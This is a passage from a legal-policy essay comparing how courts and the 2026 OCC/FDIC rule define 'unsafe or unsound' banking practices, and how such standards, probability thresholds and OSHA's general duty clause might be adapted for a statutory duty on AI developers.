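The Third Circuit adopted the limit in *Seidman v. OTS* (1994). The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which had replaced the Board, charged an officer who had approved a mortgage commitment in which the chairman of the lender's board had a conflict of interest. The court found the possible losses too remote and too small to threaten the lender's stability. It also held, without measuring any financial risk, that trying to persuade someone to withhold information from the agency was unsafe or unsound in itself. A dissenting judge would have upheld the charges that the majority threw out.

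Curry showed that *Seidman* rested on weak precedent. The court cited *Gulf Federal*, along with two Eighth Circuit cases that contain no such limit and a Fifth Circuit decision, *MCorp*, that the Supreme Court had already reversed because the lower court lacked jurisdiction. The OCC and FDIC were no more careful in 2026, when they cited *MCorp* in the Federal Register to support the imprudence element of their rule.

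In *Johnson v. OTS* (1996), the D.C. Circuit set aside an order against officers who had spent a lender's money on an unsuccessful appeal against the agency, at a time when their interests and the lender's had diverged. The court cited "the weight of case law", meaning Gulf Federal and *Seidman*. Its later decisions are looser. In *Kaplan* (1997) it spoke of undue risk to the institution, and in *Landry* (2000) it applied that test and found that a bank's continuing profits did not disprove the risk. In *Dodge* (2014) it stated the *Kaplan* test and added that the conduct had threatened financial integrity. The court matters beyond its small territory because anyone the agency sanctions may appeal there instead of in the bank's home circuit.

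The Eighth Circuit never adopted the limit. In *First National Bank of Eden* (1978) it described an unsafe practice as conduct contrary to accepted standards that "might result in abnormal risk or loss to a banking institution or shareholder". In *Northwest National Bank v. United States Department of the Treasury* (1990) it applied those words to an Arkansas bank with no further test. Curry fairly counted the decision as support for his side, but the bank's problems were clearly financial. Nineteen per cent of its loan files had deficiencies, and its own review had missed about 30 per cent of the loans that the examiner criticised. Its directors also knew that its reserve for losses was $400,000 short when they filed a report overstating it. The court mentioned *Bellaire* only to say that this time the OCC had adequate evidence about capital.

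*Greene County Bank* (1996) is clearer authority because the bank asked the Eighth Circuit to adopt the limit and the court refused, calling its own definition well settled. The FDIC had found that the bank approved and documented its trades in interest-rate futures (contracts that gain or lose value as rates move) so poorly that it ran an abnormal risk of loss.

Most of the entries below come from Curry's survey, which ends in 2014.

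| Circuit | Main decisions | Test stated | Did the limit decide a case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | *Gulf Federal*, *Bellaire* | Horne, plus a reasonably direct effect on financial soundness | Yes, in *Gulf Federal* |
| Third | *Seidman* | Horne, plus an abnormal risk to financial stability | Yes, on the conflict-of-interest charge |
| District of Columbia | *Johnson*, *Kaplan*, *Landry*, *Dodge* | Threat to financial integrity in *Johnson*; later, a reasonably foreseeable undue risk to the institution | Yes, in *Johnson* |
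| Ninth | Three decisions, 1990 to 2003 | Recites the limit | No |
| Tenth | *Frontier State Bank* and an earlier case | Horne in the earlier case; recites the limit in *Frontier* | No |
| Seventh | *Michael* (2012) | Cites authorities from both sides | No |
| Eighth | *Eden*, *Northwest*, *Greene County* | A version of Horne | No; the court rejected it |
| Second | Two decisions, 1995 and 2003 | Horne or a version of it | No |
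| Eleventh | One decision, 1993 | A version of Horne | No |

The Seventh Circuit's position is the hardest to classify. Curry read *Michael* as leaning towards Horne, but some commenters on the 2026 rule cited it in support of the limit, because the opinion also speaks of abnormal risk to an institution's "financial stability". The courts disagree much less about whose harm counts than about how severe it must be. Even the Eighth Circuit, the firmest opponent of the limit, defines the harm as risk or loss to the bank or its shareholders.

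### Curry's case against the limit

Adams had argued that his conduct could not have threatened T Bank's financial stability because the bank was profitable while he ran it. His argument assumed that a practice is unsafe or unsound only if it threatens the bank's financial stability, a limit that Curry's administrative law judge had adopted. Curry rejected the argument for several reasons, some much better than others.

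The best argument comes from the structure of section 8, which attaches extra conditions about harm to the heavier sanctions. For a ban, "financial loss or other damage" to the bank is enough. If an unsafe or unsound practice already had to threaten the bank's survival, an agency would need to prove more harm for an ordinary cease-and-desist order than Congress required for a ban. This argument is very strong against a survival test but weaker against requiring some real effect on the bank's finances, which is also a fair reading of Gulf Federal.

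Curry also relied on the purpose of the 1966 Act. Before it, the agencies could end a bank's insurance but had few milder tools, and Congress wanted them to step in before the damage was irreversible. A test met only when a bank is close to failure defeats that purpose. He added that lenders had asked Congress in 1966 for wording much like the later limit, and Congress did not adopt it. This is weak evidence, since legislatures leave proposals out for many reasons, and the Fifth Circuit had Patman's assurances as evidence for the other side.

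Curry relied too heavily on *Fidelity Federal v. De la Cuesta* (1982). The Supreme Court upheld a Board regulation allowing lenders to demand full repayment when a borrower sold the house, even where state law said otherwise. It rejected the view that the Board could supervise only a lender's internal management, and it cited Gulf Federal as making this mistake. The Fifth Circuit later accepted the correction. But as Curry admitted, the Supreme Court was citing the part of Gulf Federal about whether state or federal law governed loan contracts. He argued that the same mistake lay behind the ruling on harm. For that ruling, however, the Fifth Circuit relied on the 1966 debates and Horne's memorandum, and the distinction between internal management and outside relationships appears only later in the opinion. *De la Cuesta* also concerned the Board's power to make rules. It showed that the Board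 could have written a rule on how lenders calculate interest and punished Gulf Federal for breaking it, but not that breaking a promise to borrowers is an unsound practice when there is no rule.

The argument from later legislation has a similar gap. In 1989 Congress let the agencies order restitution if a bank had enriched itself unjustly or recklessly disregarded the law. That undermines one of the Fifth Circuit's objections, because Congress accepted that an order may cost a bank money. But restitution is a remedy, and an agency still needs a ground for ordering it. A violation of a consumer law would be enough, so the 1989 change is consistent with a narrow reading of "unsafe or unsound".

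Curry relied on the harm that mistreating customers can do to the bank, and never claimed that harm to customers was enough by itself. A bank that cheats its borrowers may have to pay compensation and perhaps punitive damages. It may also damage its reputation, and the OCC's handbook then listed reputation risk as one of eight categories of risk. On his reading, the agency can protect customers to the extent that their injuries also harm the bank.

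### What the 2026 rule settles

The OCC and FDIC have since settled the question for the banks they supervise, mostly against Curry. Their rule recognises only harm to the bank's finances and risk to the insurance fund. The financial harms it lists match the components of the confidential ratings, except for management. Examiners who think a bank's managers ignore warnings can still lower the management rating, but to allege an unsafe or unsound practice they must show the neglect's likely effect on the other five components or on the insurance fund.

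The rule is narrower than Horne's definition and wider than the strictest reading of Gulf Federal. Some commenters asked the agencies to count only harm that threatened a bank's ability to stay in business. According to the Federal Register, the agencies did not think the court decisions required that, and they chose "material" harm instead. They also adjust materiality to the bank's size and risk, which answers one of Curry's objections to the limit, that a large bank could absorb a loss that would condemn a small one.

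Curry's structural argument now weakens the case for his own agency's rule. An agency that has met the 2026 definition has usually shown likely material harm already, so Congress's Tier 2 test of more than a minimal loss adds little. The similar conflict over bans disappears because the rule does not cover individuals. In a comment letter on the proposal, Daniel Sufranski argued that in section 8 the phrase already had the specific meaning Horne gave it, and that the proposed definition was contrary to law. The agencies replied to critics that their definition fits within the power Congress gave them. Their position is stronger if they are choosing to use only part of that power than if they mean the rule to state everything the phrase can mean.

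One commenter pointed out that a large bank can cause or spread a problem without suffering much financially. The agencies answered that risk to the financial system is a separate concept from safety and soundness. Other commenters wanted consumer harm included, but the agencies said that this went beyond the statutes behind the rule. Consumer harm counts only if it also endangers the bank or involves a violation of law, so Gulf Federal would almost certainly win its case again under this rule.

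Section 8 defines harm narrowly, but many other laws protect people outside the bank. Congress has passed specific laws for bank customers, for example on fair access to credit and electronic payments. Breaking such a law can justify an MRA even if the harm to customers is not financial. At banks with more than $10 billion in assets, the OCC and FDIC leave federal consumer finance laws to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

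The split between circuits still matters for individuals, who remain under the older case law. A bank officer in Texas can invoke Gulf Federal, while an officer in Arkansas who did the same thing faces the Eighth Circuit's definition. Either could appeal to the D.C. Circuit instead.

### The separate rule on reputation

The two agencies have also closed most of Curry's indirect route. In April 2026 they adopted a rule on reputation risk that they had proposed the previous October. As proposed, the rule would stop examiners from criticising or taking action against a bank because of reputation risk. It would also stop them from pressing a bank to drop customers over their political, social, cultural or religious views, or over lawful but politically unpopular business.

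In the dispute over "debanking", critics accuse supervisors of using vague worries about a bank's reputation to push it away from unpopular customers. The charge is plausible, whether or not it is true in particular cases, because it is hard to prove or disprove that a customer damages a bank's reputation. The Fifth Circuit had the same worry in 1981, when it refused to let the Board act as "proctor for public opinion".

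Bad publicity that leads depositors to withdraw their money can still count towards an unsafe or unsound practice, but the examiner has to argue that it threatens the bank's liquidity. The court in Gulf Federal made nearly the same distinction between public doubt about a lender's solvency and public doubt about how it treats its customers.

### A profitable developer and the people outside it

If Congress copied the 2026 definition for AI and changed only "institution" to "developer", the text would miss some serious harms to the public. For example, a developer might release a model without checking whether it helps criminals break into hospital computer systems. If criminals then used it to do so, the hospitals would pay for the damage and patients would go untreated, while the developer collected its subscription fees and saved the cost of the tests. An official applying the copied text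 would find no harm to the developer's capital, earnings or liquidity, and so would have no case. The official would have a stronger case against a developer that ran short of cash because it spent so much on safety.

Curry's indirect route helps only a little. Victims may sue and customers may leave, so the company does bear some of the harm. But hospitals may never learn which model the criminals used. A company also can't lose more than it owns. If a developer worth $50 billion contributes to a disaster costing $500 billion, its own loss is at most a tenth of the damage, and the proportion falls as the disaster grows. A test based on the company's losses is therefore least accurate for the largest disasters, which supervision is most needed to prevent.

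Banks create a similar gap, because a failed bank may owe far more than it has. Congress filled it with deposit insurance, which shifts depositors' losses to one fund. Outside the bank, only that fund's losses count under the 2026 definition. No comparable fund covers losses caused by AI developers.

A legislature could create an insurance fund, financed by the developers, and make "a material risk of loss to the fund" the test. This would keep the standard close to the bank model and give the fund's managers a reason to watch developers closely. But the legislature would still have to define the protected interest when it wrote the claims rules, because it would have to decide which deaths, injuries and losses the fund covered and set a schedule of payments.

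It is simpler to name the protected interest in the duty itself. The wording has to be narrow because a duty to avoid "harm to the public" would recreate the problem in Gulf Federal on a larger scale. Officials could use it against a model that expressed unpopular opinions, replaced workers or copied an artist's style. The debanking dispute is about pressure on banks over whom they may serve, and it suggests that AI developers could face similar pressure over what their models may say.

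A better choice is a closed list of serious harms to people outside the company. The list should include death, serious injury, and major damage to property or to services such as power, water and hospitals. A legislature might add a developer's loss of the ability to control or shut down its own system. Unlike the other items, this could happen before anyone is harmed, but bank law has a close parallel in the 2026 rule's example of the bank without emergency funding.

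The developer's paying customers need this duty less than strangers do. Gulf Federal's borrowers had contracts, could have sued under them, and mostly seemed content. A patient in a hospital that loses power has no contract with the developer and can't avoid the risk by choosing another product. Contract and consumer law can handle ordinary disputes over billing or service, as the Fifth Circuit wanted.

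### What replaces financial soundness as a limit

The idea of financial soundness keeps bank examiners away from some subjects. It also gives them figures to work from and a sense of scale, since $80,000 is plainly little to a lender with $75 million. A list of harms only defines the subjects, so an AI statute would need three further limits to make up for the missing figures and sense of scale.

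One option is to require a minimum severity of harm to victims, measured in deaths, injuries or money, before officials can act. This threshold should not vary with the developer's wealth. If officials compared the harm with the company's assets, as the Fifth Circuit did in a footnote, the richest developer could do the most damage before they could act.

The second is a causal link. Gulf Federal's phrase "reasonably direct effect" would work well here if it referred to the listed harms rather than the company's finances. The practice would have to increase the risk of a listed harm through what the developer's models do, or through someone stealing or misusing them. Without this requirement, an official could connect almost any management failing, such as high staff turnover, to safety.

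The third is a list of exclusions, like the 2026 rule's exclusion of unrelated reputation risk. The list should include the company's reputation, the lawful opinions its models express, and effects on jobs and competition. A legislature can address those through other laws if it wants to.

The table compares the three versions on invented cases in which the agency has already proved imprudence and the harm is probable enough.

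| Developer's conduct | Copy of the 2026 rule | Duty to avoid "harm to the public" | Duty tied to listed harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcharges 400 customers by $200 each | Not covered | Arguably covered | Not covered |
| Releases a model whose lawful opinions anger many people | Covered only if the company's finances suffer | Covered if officials share the anger | Not covered |
| Guards a model that could help make a biological weapon so poorly that thieves could copy it | Covered only if the theft would hurt the company's finances | Covered | Covered |
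| Spends so heavily on computing that it may run out of cash | Covered | Arguably covered | Covered only if the shortage weakens its safeguards |
| Lets an unreleased model rewrite training software with no human review | Covered only if the company's finances suffer | Arguably covered | Covered if the agency can show how a flaw could lead to a listed harm |

Bank law protects the institution's finances. Under an AI duty, a developer's finances would be at most evidence of risk, because a company close to failure may cut its security staff or rush a release. An AI supervisor would therefore have reason to ask for the accounts, but could not act on a weak balance sheet alone.

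Misleading the supervisor should be a breach whether or not it harms or endangers anyone. In *Seidman*, the Third Circuit treated an attempt to keep information from the agency as unsafe in itself, because an agency cannot supervise if it cannot learn the facts. The court stretched the definition of "unsafe" to do this, which a drafter can avoid by making it a separate breach to mislead the supervisor.

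A standard that protects outsiders also makes the agency's job harder. When a bank's loans go bad, the overdue payments appear in its books, and an examiner can show a judge the figures while the bank is still open. A developer's accounts contain no comparable evidence about a stolen model or a failing power grid. Until a listed harm happens, the agency has to base its case on an estimate of how likely that harm is.

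## How likely the harm must be, and the problem of rare catastrophes

Since 1966, judges and bank agencies have used about half a dozen formulas to decide how likely harm must be before officials may act. Nearly all of them give the same result for a bank full of bad loans, but they give different results when the harm would be enormous and the chance of it in any one year is tiny.

### From "possible" to "likely"

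Horne's wording sets the lowest bar, because abnormal risk need only be a "possible" consequence of a practice. Almost anything is possible, so the test depends mostly on whether the risk is "abnormal". An agency has only to show that the bank is running more risk than a prudent bank would, which it can do by comparing banks, without estimating the chance of disaster.

The D.C. Circuit requires a "reasonably foreseeable undue risk" to the institution. A bank can respond that nobody in its position could have foreseen the danger. It seems the bank could also argue that the risk was not "undue" because it had a good enough reason to take it, though the word provides no formula for deciding whether the reason was good enough. Under the Federal Reserve staff's April 2026 test, the probability of harm must itself be abnormal, however bad the outcome would be.

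The OCC and FDIC have gone furthest in the other direction by requiring that harm be "likely". When they proposed the word, they invited comment on whether to attach a number to it, such as 10 or 51 per cent. According to the Federal Register, some commenters wanted 51 per cent, one thought "likely" could mean "very probable", and others said that nobody can credibly quantify future events. One cited the Seventh Circuit's *Michael* decision to support "more likely than not". The agencies replied that the court had been discussing a different phrase in section 8, which concerns losses a bank "will probably suffer" and applies when an agency wants to ban an individual.

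The agencies declined to set a numerical threshold for how likely the harm must be. They also declined to require that harm be more likely than not, so a 40 per cent chance may still qualify. In the proposal, they had added that the conduct must be "sufficiently proximate" to the harm.

Several commenters also asked over what period the harm must be likely. The period matters because a risk that persists long enough will usually become likely. The agencies did not set one, saying it would depend on the facts, including how certain the projected conditions are and how large the harm would be. An examiner could therefore look further ahead when the potential harm is larger. This is the only place in the agencies' explanation of "likely" where they let the size of the harm make up for a low probability.

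Critics of the word "likely" argued that officials who can step in only once serious harm is likely will often be too late. Some added that the word would stop the agencies from dealing with low-probability, high-impact risks at all. One group preferred "reasonably foreseeable", arguing that a risk can be excessive even if a bad outcome isn't likely. Another commenter suggested harm "under stress conditions that are plausible". The agencies kept "likely" and pointed to the lower threshold for a matter requiring attention.

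Under that threshold, examiners first ask what conditions are foreseeable, and then whether they could expect material harm under those conditions. In the agencies' Silicon Valley Bank example, examiners could therefore have objected to the bank's vulnerability to rising interest rates without forecasting the rise. But the agencies excluded "speculative concerns about future harm", and an examiner would have needed facts to support the view that rates might rise.

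The two-part test is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty, but it is hard to enforce. To compel a bank that refuses to fix an MRA, the agency must still prove that harm is likely, and for a rare event it may not have that proof until the event happens. In its estimate of the rule's effects, the OCC acknowledged that a narrower MRA standard could delay the discovery of risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank's failure, although it thought this unlikely.

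### Frontier State Bank's hypothetical loss

Under the older wording, the FDIC obtained an order against Frontier State Bank in Oklahoma largely because of a possible loss, while the bank was still making money. The bank had been borrowing short-term to buy long-term investments since 2002, and FDIC examiners objected in February 2004. That November the bank agreed in a memorandum of understanding to hold core capital equal to 7 per cent of its assets and to develop an acceptable way of measuring its interest-rate risk.

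The examiners were still worried in 2008, and the FDIC filed charges. According to American Banker, Frontier counted as well capitalised at the time of the examination that led to the charges. Frontier's side complained that the charges contained no allegations about earnings or asset quality, the usual causes of bank failure.

The FDIC's most dramatic evidence was its staff's calculation of what would happen if interest rates rose by two percentage points. Frontier had invested mostly in bundles of home loans, and homeowners repay low-rate mortgages more slowly when new ones cost more. The average life of the portfolio would lengthen from 3.33 years to 11.28, and its value would fall by nearly $82 million, or 156 per cent of the bank's core capital.

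Frontier's expert called the rate scenario unrealistic because rates would never jump two points overnight and stay there for eleven years. The FDIC's expert replied that a rise spread over six months would do comparable damage. The bank also produced records of earlier two-point changes that had not caused such losses. O'Brien thought the facts "fairly debatable", but he only had to decide whether the FDIC's conclusion was reasonable. He did not require the agency to show that a two-point rise was probable.

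The order did not rest on the hypothetical alone. The gap between the interest Frontier earned and the interest it paid had narrowed by 51 per cent between 2004 and 2007. The bank also relied heavily on lenders who might withdraw in a crisis. Its dependency ratio, the FDIC's measure of this reliance, was about 62 per cent, against 45 per cent for American banks on average and 26 per cent for similar banks. The order required Frontier to lower the ratio to 45 per cent and raise its core capital to 10 per cent of assets.

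The dispute over how Frontier measured its risk is more useful for AI than the hypothetical. The bank criticised the FDIC's forecast for relying on commercial data from Bloomberg, which the bank's expert said had no correlation with how the bonds performed. But the bank's main model used the same data. Frontier answered that it checked the model's predictions against results every quarter, and that in the last quarter of 2007 the two differed by only 3.13 per cent.

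O'Brien granted that the bank "has a point" but still upheld the finding that the model was inadequate, partly because past results cover only the rate changes that have occurred. Checking the model against them could not show how it would perform in a kind of market new to the bank. The FDIC could thus fault Frontier for running a large risk without a reliable way to measure it, and did not have to prove the size of the risk with a reliable model of its own.

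If an AI developer has released ten models without a disaster, that record is good evidence about similar models and attackers, but much weaker evidence about a more capable model or a more skilled attacker. An official who can't establish the probability of a catastrophe might still be able to prove that the developer made no serious attempt to estimate it.

This approach can also be unfair. FDIC examiners had at least suggested that Frontier use the data that the agency later criticised it for using. O'Brien recognised the "inequity" but found no sign of bad faith, only that everyone's knowledge of the data had changed. O'Brien thought it would be imprudent to let the bank keep using figures that both sides now distrusted. AI supervisors will often change their minds about which tests are reliable, and developers will complain of the same unfairness.

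Frontier would have a better defence today. Under the 2026 rule, the FDIC would have to show that material harm was likely, so the central question would be whether a two-point rise in rates was realistic. Examiners could probably still issue an MRA, because the agencies' example also concerns rising rates. To obtain a contested order, the FDIC might rely on the part of the definition that protects the insurance fund.

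### A practice with a one-in-a-thousand yearly risk

To compare the thresholds, suppose an AI developer protects a dangerous model so poorly that, each year, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that thieves copy it and use it in an attack that kills 10,000 people. Assume that everyone accepts these figures, that the statute counts the deaths of outsiders as harm, that the developer's security is plainly imprudent, and that the risk is constant and independent from year to year.

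The expected toll is the probability times the number of deaths, 0.001 × 10,000, or 10 deaths a year. The chance of at least one attack in *n* years is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1 per cent over ten years. It reaches 10 per cent, the lower of the two figures the agencies mentioned, after about 106 years, and 50 per cent after about 693 years. An official who may look ahead only as far as a company's plans extend could never call this attack likely.

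| Threshold | What officials must show | Result for this practice |
|---|---|---|
| Horne | Possible consequences that include abnormal risk | Met, if prudent developers run a much smaller risk |
| D.C. Circuit | A reasonably foreseeable undue risk | Met, if the danger of theft was foreseeable and the savings do not justify it |
| Federal Reserve staff, April 2026 | An abnormal probability of abnormal harm | Met only if 0.1 per cent is well above normal |
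| 2026 rule, MRA | Harm that could reasonably be expected under foreseeable conditions | Depends on how the examiner divides up the 0.1 per cent |
| 2026 rule, financial-harm wording adapted to deaths | Likely material harm | Not met |
| 2026 rule, insurance-fund wording adapted to deaths | A practice likely to present a material risk of the attack | Probably met, if the practice greatly raises the probability |
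| Workplace general duty clause | Death or serious harm likely if the accident happens | Met, unless the chain of events is freakish |

An examiner who is free to choose where to divide the chain of events leading to the harm can influence the MRA result. The same yearly risk of 0.1 per cent might consist of a 0.2 per cent chance that a capable group tries to steal the model and a 50 per cent chance that an attempt ends in the attack. The harm is then to be expected once somebody tries, but it is disputable whether so rare an attempt is a reasonably foreseeable condition. Or the risk might consist of a 10 per cent chance of an attempt and a 1 per cent chance that the attempt leads to the attack. Attempts are then plainly foreseeable, but nobody would expect mass death to follow from one. This was hardly a problem in the Silicon Valley Bank example, since everybody would naturally separate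 the movement of interest rates from its effect on the bank.

The financial-harm wording, adapted to deaths, gives an odd result. If a developer's warehouse robots had a 60 per cent chance each year of killing one person, officials could act because that death is likely, even though the expected toll is only 0.6 deaths a year. They could not act against the poorly guarded model, although its expected toll is nearly 17 times as high.

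Assessing one company at a time also understates the total risk. If six developers guard such models equally badly and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one attack in ten years is about 5.8 per cent, even though each could truthfully say that it contributed about 1 per cent.

A threshold based on probability multiplied by gravity avoids these results. Judge Hand, who decided the tugboat radio case, later set out such a test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which concerned an unattended barge that broke loose. He wrote that an owner's duty to take a precaution depends on whether its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the gravity of the injury. Suppose that better security for the model would cost $20 million a year, and that officials value preventing one death at $10 million. The expected toll of 10 deaths a year is then valued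 at $100 million, so the developer should pay for the security.

This calculation depends on the yearly chance of an attack, which nobody can measure well. If the true chance is 0.01 per cent, the expected toll is one death, worth $10 million, and the security is not worth its price. If the chance is 1 per cent, the expected toll is 100 deaths, worth $1 billion, which is far more than the $20 million the security costs. Experts who have never seen such an attack could easily disagree about the chance by a factor of ten in either direction. The agencies refused to make bank examiners quantify their findings for the same reason, saying that numbers built on subjective assumptions would give "a false sense of precision".

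"Likely" avoids this weakness, because all three estimates fall short of it over any ordinary planning period. But it also treats a risk of one death a year the same as a risk of a hundred. That may be acceptable for banks, because the insurance fund can recover its losses from a bank failure by charging the surviving banks more. Nothing comparable can reverse 10,000 deaths, so a legislature has reason to accept more false alarms from an AI supervisor than from a bank examiner. False alarms do harm too, though, and a duty that treated every imaginable disaster as a breach would give officials power over anything a developer did.

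### The insurance fund as a model for catastrophe

The 2026 rule already treats one kind of rare event differently. An imprudent practice is also unsafe or unsound if continuing it is likely to "present a material risk of loss" to the Deposit Insurance Fund. The agency has to show only that the practice will probably expose the fund to a material risk of loss, not that the fund will probably lose money.

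The agencies kept the provision even though two commenters called it superfluous. The commenters reasoned that the fund loses money only when a bank fails, and that a failed bank has obviously suffered material harm to its finances. The agencies explain in the Federal Register that they want the provision to cover any practice that "materially increases the probability" that a bank will fail and expose the fund to loss, even while the bank looks healthy, as in their example of the bank without emergency funding.

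Frontier had the same defect. Its "Bank Liquidity Crisis Plan" listed nine tasks, such as raising capital and answering questions from the media, and made the bank's president responsible for them. The administrative law judge called the plan "overly general", which O'Brien thought too kind. The plan arranged no emergency funding and defined no stress-test scenarios. The FDIC could now bring this sort of evidence, together with a possible loss of 156 per cent of core capital, under the insurance-fund provision without forecasting the direction of interest rates.

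An AI statute could adopt this idea by banning imprudent practices that materially increase the probability of a listed catastrophe. The main advantage is that officials can often show an increase without knowing the original probability. For example, a security specialist can testify that storing a model on an internet-connected computer, with a password shared by 200 employees, makes theft much easier than it was under the developer's previous arrangements. The specialist can do this even though nobody knows whether the yearly chance of a catastrophic theft is one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. Courts are used to hearing this kind of evidence.

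Somebody would still have to decide what "materially" means. Suppose that ordinary security would leave the yearly chance of the attack at 0.01 per cent and the developer's carelessness raises it to 0.1 per cent. Lawyers could describe the increase as tenfold or as nine-hundredths of a percentage point, depending on which helped their side. A relative measure alone would be too broad, because a practice that raised the chance from one in a billion to one in a hundred million would also increase it tenfold. With 10,000 lives at stake, the careless storage adds about nine expected deaths a year, and the other practice adds fewer than one in ten thousand years. To distinguish these cases, the definition of "materially" has to depend on the number of people who would die.

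The agencies read their own provision the other way. When a commenter said that a small bank could never present a material risk to the fund, they answered that the test concerns "the risk of loss, not the potential amount of loss". This reading makes sense for banks, because otherwise a small bank could neglect anything without meeting the test. But if a drafter copied the provision and this explanation into an AI statute, the test would ignore the size of the potential harm, which is what sets catastrophes apart.

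Bank supervisors also have many more institutions to learn from than an AI supervisor would. The OCC and FDIC together supervise 3,686. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, three or four would fail annually, and examiners could study what those banks had in common to learn which practices make failure more likely. Six AI developers with the same yearly chance of a catastrophe would produce one about every 167 years on average, so an AI supervisor would need to rely on near misses, experiments, simulated attacks and comparisons with other industries.

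The agencies also narrowed the provision by refusing to consider how difficult a bank would be to wind up after it failed, because they apply the standard to banks that are still operating. An AI duty should not copy this limit. How many people die depends partly on whether a developer can detect a theft within hours, warn hospitals and power companies, or shut down a model that is behaving dangerously. The assessment of a practice should therefore include these preparations, even though they become useful only after something has gone wrong.

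### The workplace general duty clause

American law has imposed an open-ended duty about physical harm on nearly all private employers for more than fifty years, and that duty treats probability quite differently from bank law. The general duty clause, section 5(a)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (29 U.S.C. 654(a)(1)), requires an employer to keep its workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are killing or seriously injuring people, or are likely to. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, enforces the clause, which fills the gaps between OSHA's detailed rules. Mondaq's *OSHA Changes Over The Past Half-Century* lists heat, ergonomics and workplace violence among the hazards the clause covers.

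The leading interpretation comes from a D.C. Circuit case, *National Realty and Construction Company v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1973). A construction foreman riding on the running board of a front-end loader was killed when it went off a ramp. The court required the government to prove that the employer had failed to keep the workplace free of a hazard, that the hazard was recognised, and that it was causing or likely to cause death or serious harm. It also held that Congress had meant to cover only preventable hazards, so officials must specify what the employer should have done and show that those steps were feasible and likely to help. Later decisions treat this requirement as a fourth element.

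National Realty won on that last point. It had a policy against riding on equipment, and the government had not shown what further steps would have enforced the policy better. An employee's death did not substitute for that proof.

The court was much less favourable to the company on likelihood. It observed in a footnote that any single ride on a loader probably carries far less than a 50 per cent chance of a serious accident, but that a mathematical test of this kind would be improper. If the practice could lead to serious harm other than through "a freakish or utterly implausible concurrence of circumstances", courts should give considerable deference to the Review Commission, the independent body that hears employers' challenges to OSHA's citations. The Commission and several appeals courts came to read the clause as concerning how serious the injury would probably be if the accident happened,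 not how probable the accident was.

On this reading, the clause easily covers the poorly guarded model. If the attack happens, people will almost certainly die, and the theft of a valuable file is not a freak event. It hardly matters whether the probability is 0.1 per cent or ten times higher or lower, which is an advantage when nobody knows the true figure.

Such a low threshold can work because the other elements of the test limit it. A "recognised" hazard is one known to the employer or to safety experts familiar with the industry. This differs from the accepted standard of prudence in a bank case, because experts may recognise a danger long before anyone agrees on how to prevent it. Theft of a dangerous model would already pass this test. It would be harder to show that other AI hazards are recognised, since experts still disagree about whether some of them are real. The requirement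 of a feasible precaution protects an employer who could have done nothing useful.

A critic could object that the probability element would exclude nothing, because almost any powerful model might contribute to a disaster. The word "freakish" does exclude some disasters, but it is vague, and people disagree about which AI disasters are far-fetched. Both *National Realty* and the case that tested the clause most severely also began with a death. A court that knows how one accident happened will find it easier to believe that another could happen than a court that must imagine an unprecedented event.

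The later case, *SeaWorld of Florida v. Perez* (2014), arose after a killer whale named Tilikum killed his trainer, Dawn Brancheau, at SeaWorld's Orlando park in February 2010. OSHA cited the company under the general duty clause for exposing trainers to the danger of close contact with the whales during performances. Although such deaths were rare compared with the number of shows, the D.C. Circuit upheld the citation and ruled that the company had to use barriers or keep a minimum distance between trainers and whales. SeaWorld's own incident reports and its managers' warnings about Tilikum helped prove that it recognised the hazard.

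Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, dissented. He objected that OSHA was trying to regulate a danger inherent in the activity, not that another death was too improbable. He wrote that Congress knew in 1970 that football, boxing and the circus were dangerous, and could not plausibly have silently authorised the Labor Department to ban punt returns or speeding in motor races. The majority thought close contact with whales was less essential to SeaWorld's shows than tackling is to football, and SeaWorld had already kept its trainers out of the water after Brancheau's death.

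Eleven years later the Labor Department adopted the dissent's view. OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause*, published on 1 July 2025, proposed to stop using the clause against certain inherently risky activities. The change would cover only professional or performance-based jobs in which the risky activity is a core part of the work and the employer cannot remove the danger without fundamentally changing that activity. The proposal included an open-ended list of sectors and did not define the key terms.

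OSHA's reasons were mainly legal. It cited Supreme Court decisions since 2022 holding that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political significance. One of them blocked OSHA's requirement that large employers have workers vaccinated or tested for Covid-19. OSHA now thought that using a general phrase such as "recognized hazards" to reshape professional sport or live entertainment might exceed its power.

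The practical effect looks small. OSHA estimated that the limit would apply to about 1,500 employees and 514 employers and would save roughly $514,000 a year, although these numbers rest largely on the agency's own assumptions. The proposal still drew a disproportionate reaction, with 865 comments, and OSHA extended the comment deadline from 2 September to 1 November 2025. JD Supra's *OSHA's Proposed General Duty Clause Modifications* describes the response as strongly negative and attributes this to a misunderstanding of how little would change, because employers would still have to make reasonable efforts to reduce risks without altering the nature of the work.

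In July 2026, J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026) listed the proposal among several that would go to public hearings starting on 19 August. No final rule had been reported by early October, so the *SeaWorld* decision still stands, although OSHA, which won the case, has said it prefers the losing side's argument.

An AI developer could make Kavanaugh's argument with some force, saying that training models with dangerous abilities is its core business and that a legislature which wrote only "recognised hazards" or "unsafe practices" never meant to let officials stop it. The exception OSHA proposed would not help the developer in most disputes, because securing a model, testing it before release and having a person review changes to training software all reduce the danger without fundamentally altering the work. The argument is strongest when officials conclude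 that no available precaution is good enough and order the developer not to train the model at all. A legislature that wants officials to have this power would be wise to grant it explicitly.

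## Turning poor safety culture into conduct that can be charged

It is easier to charge a company for leaving a dangerous model on an unprotected computer than for having a culture in which several engineers knew about the computer and had learned that raising such problems was bad for their careers. Section 8 has a similar gap. It lets an agency act against an unsafe or unsound "practice", which under the 2026 rule includes a single act or failure to act. A culture consists partly of acts and omissions, but also of what people believe and expect of each other, and an agency cannot order people to change their beliefs.

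Bank agencies generally accuse directors or managers of particular failures, without using the word "culture" in the charge. They then use evidence about the company's habits to explain how the failures happened and how far they spread.

### Bay Bank and the charge of bad management

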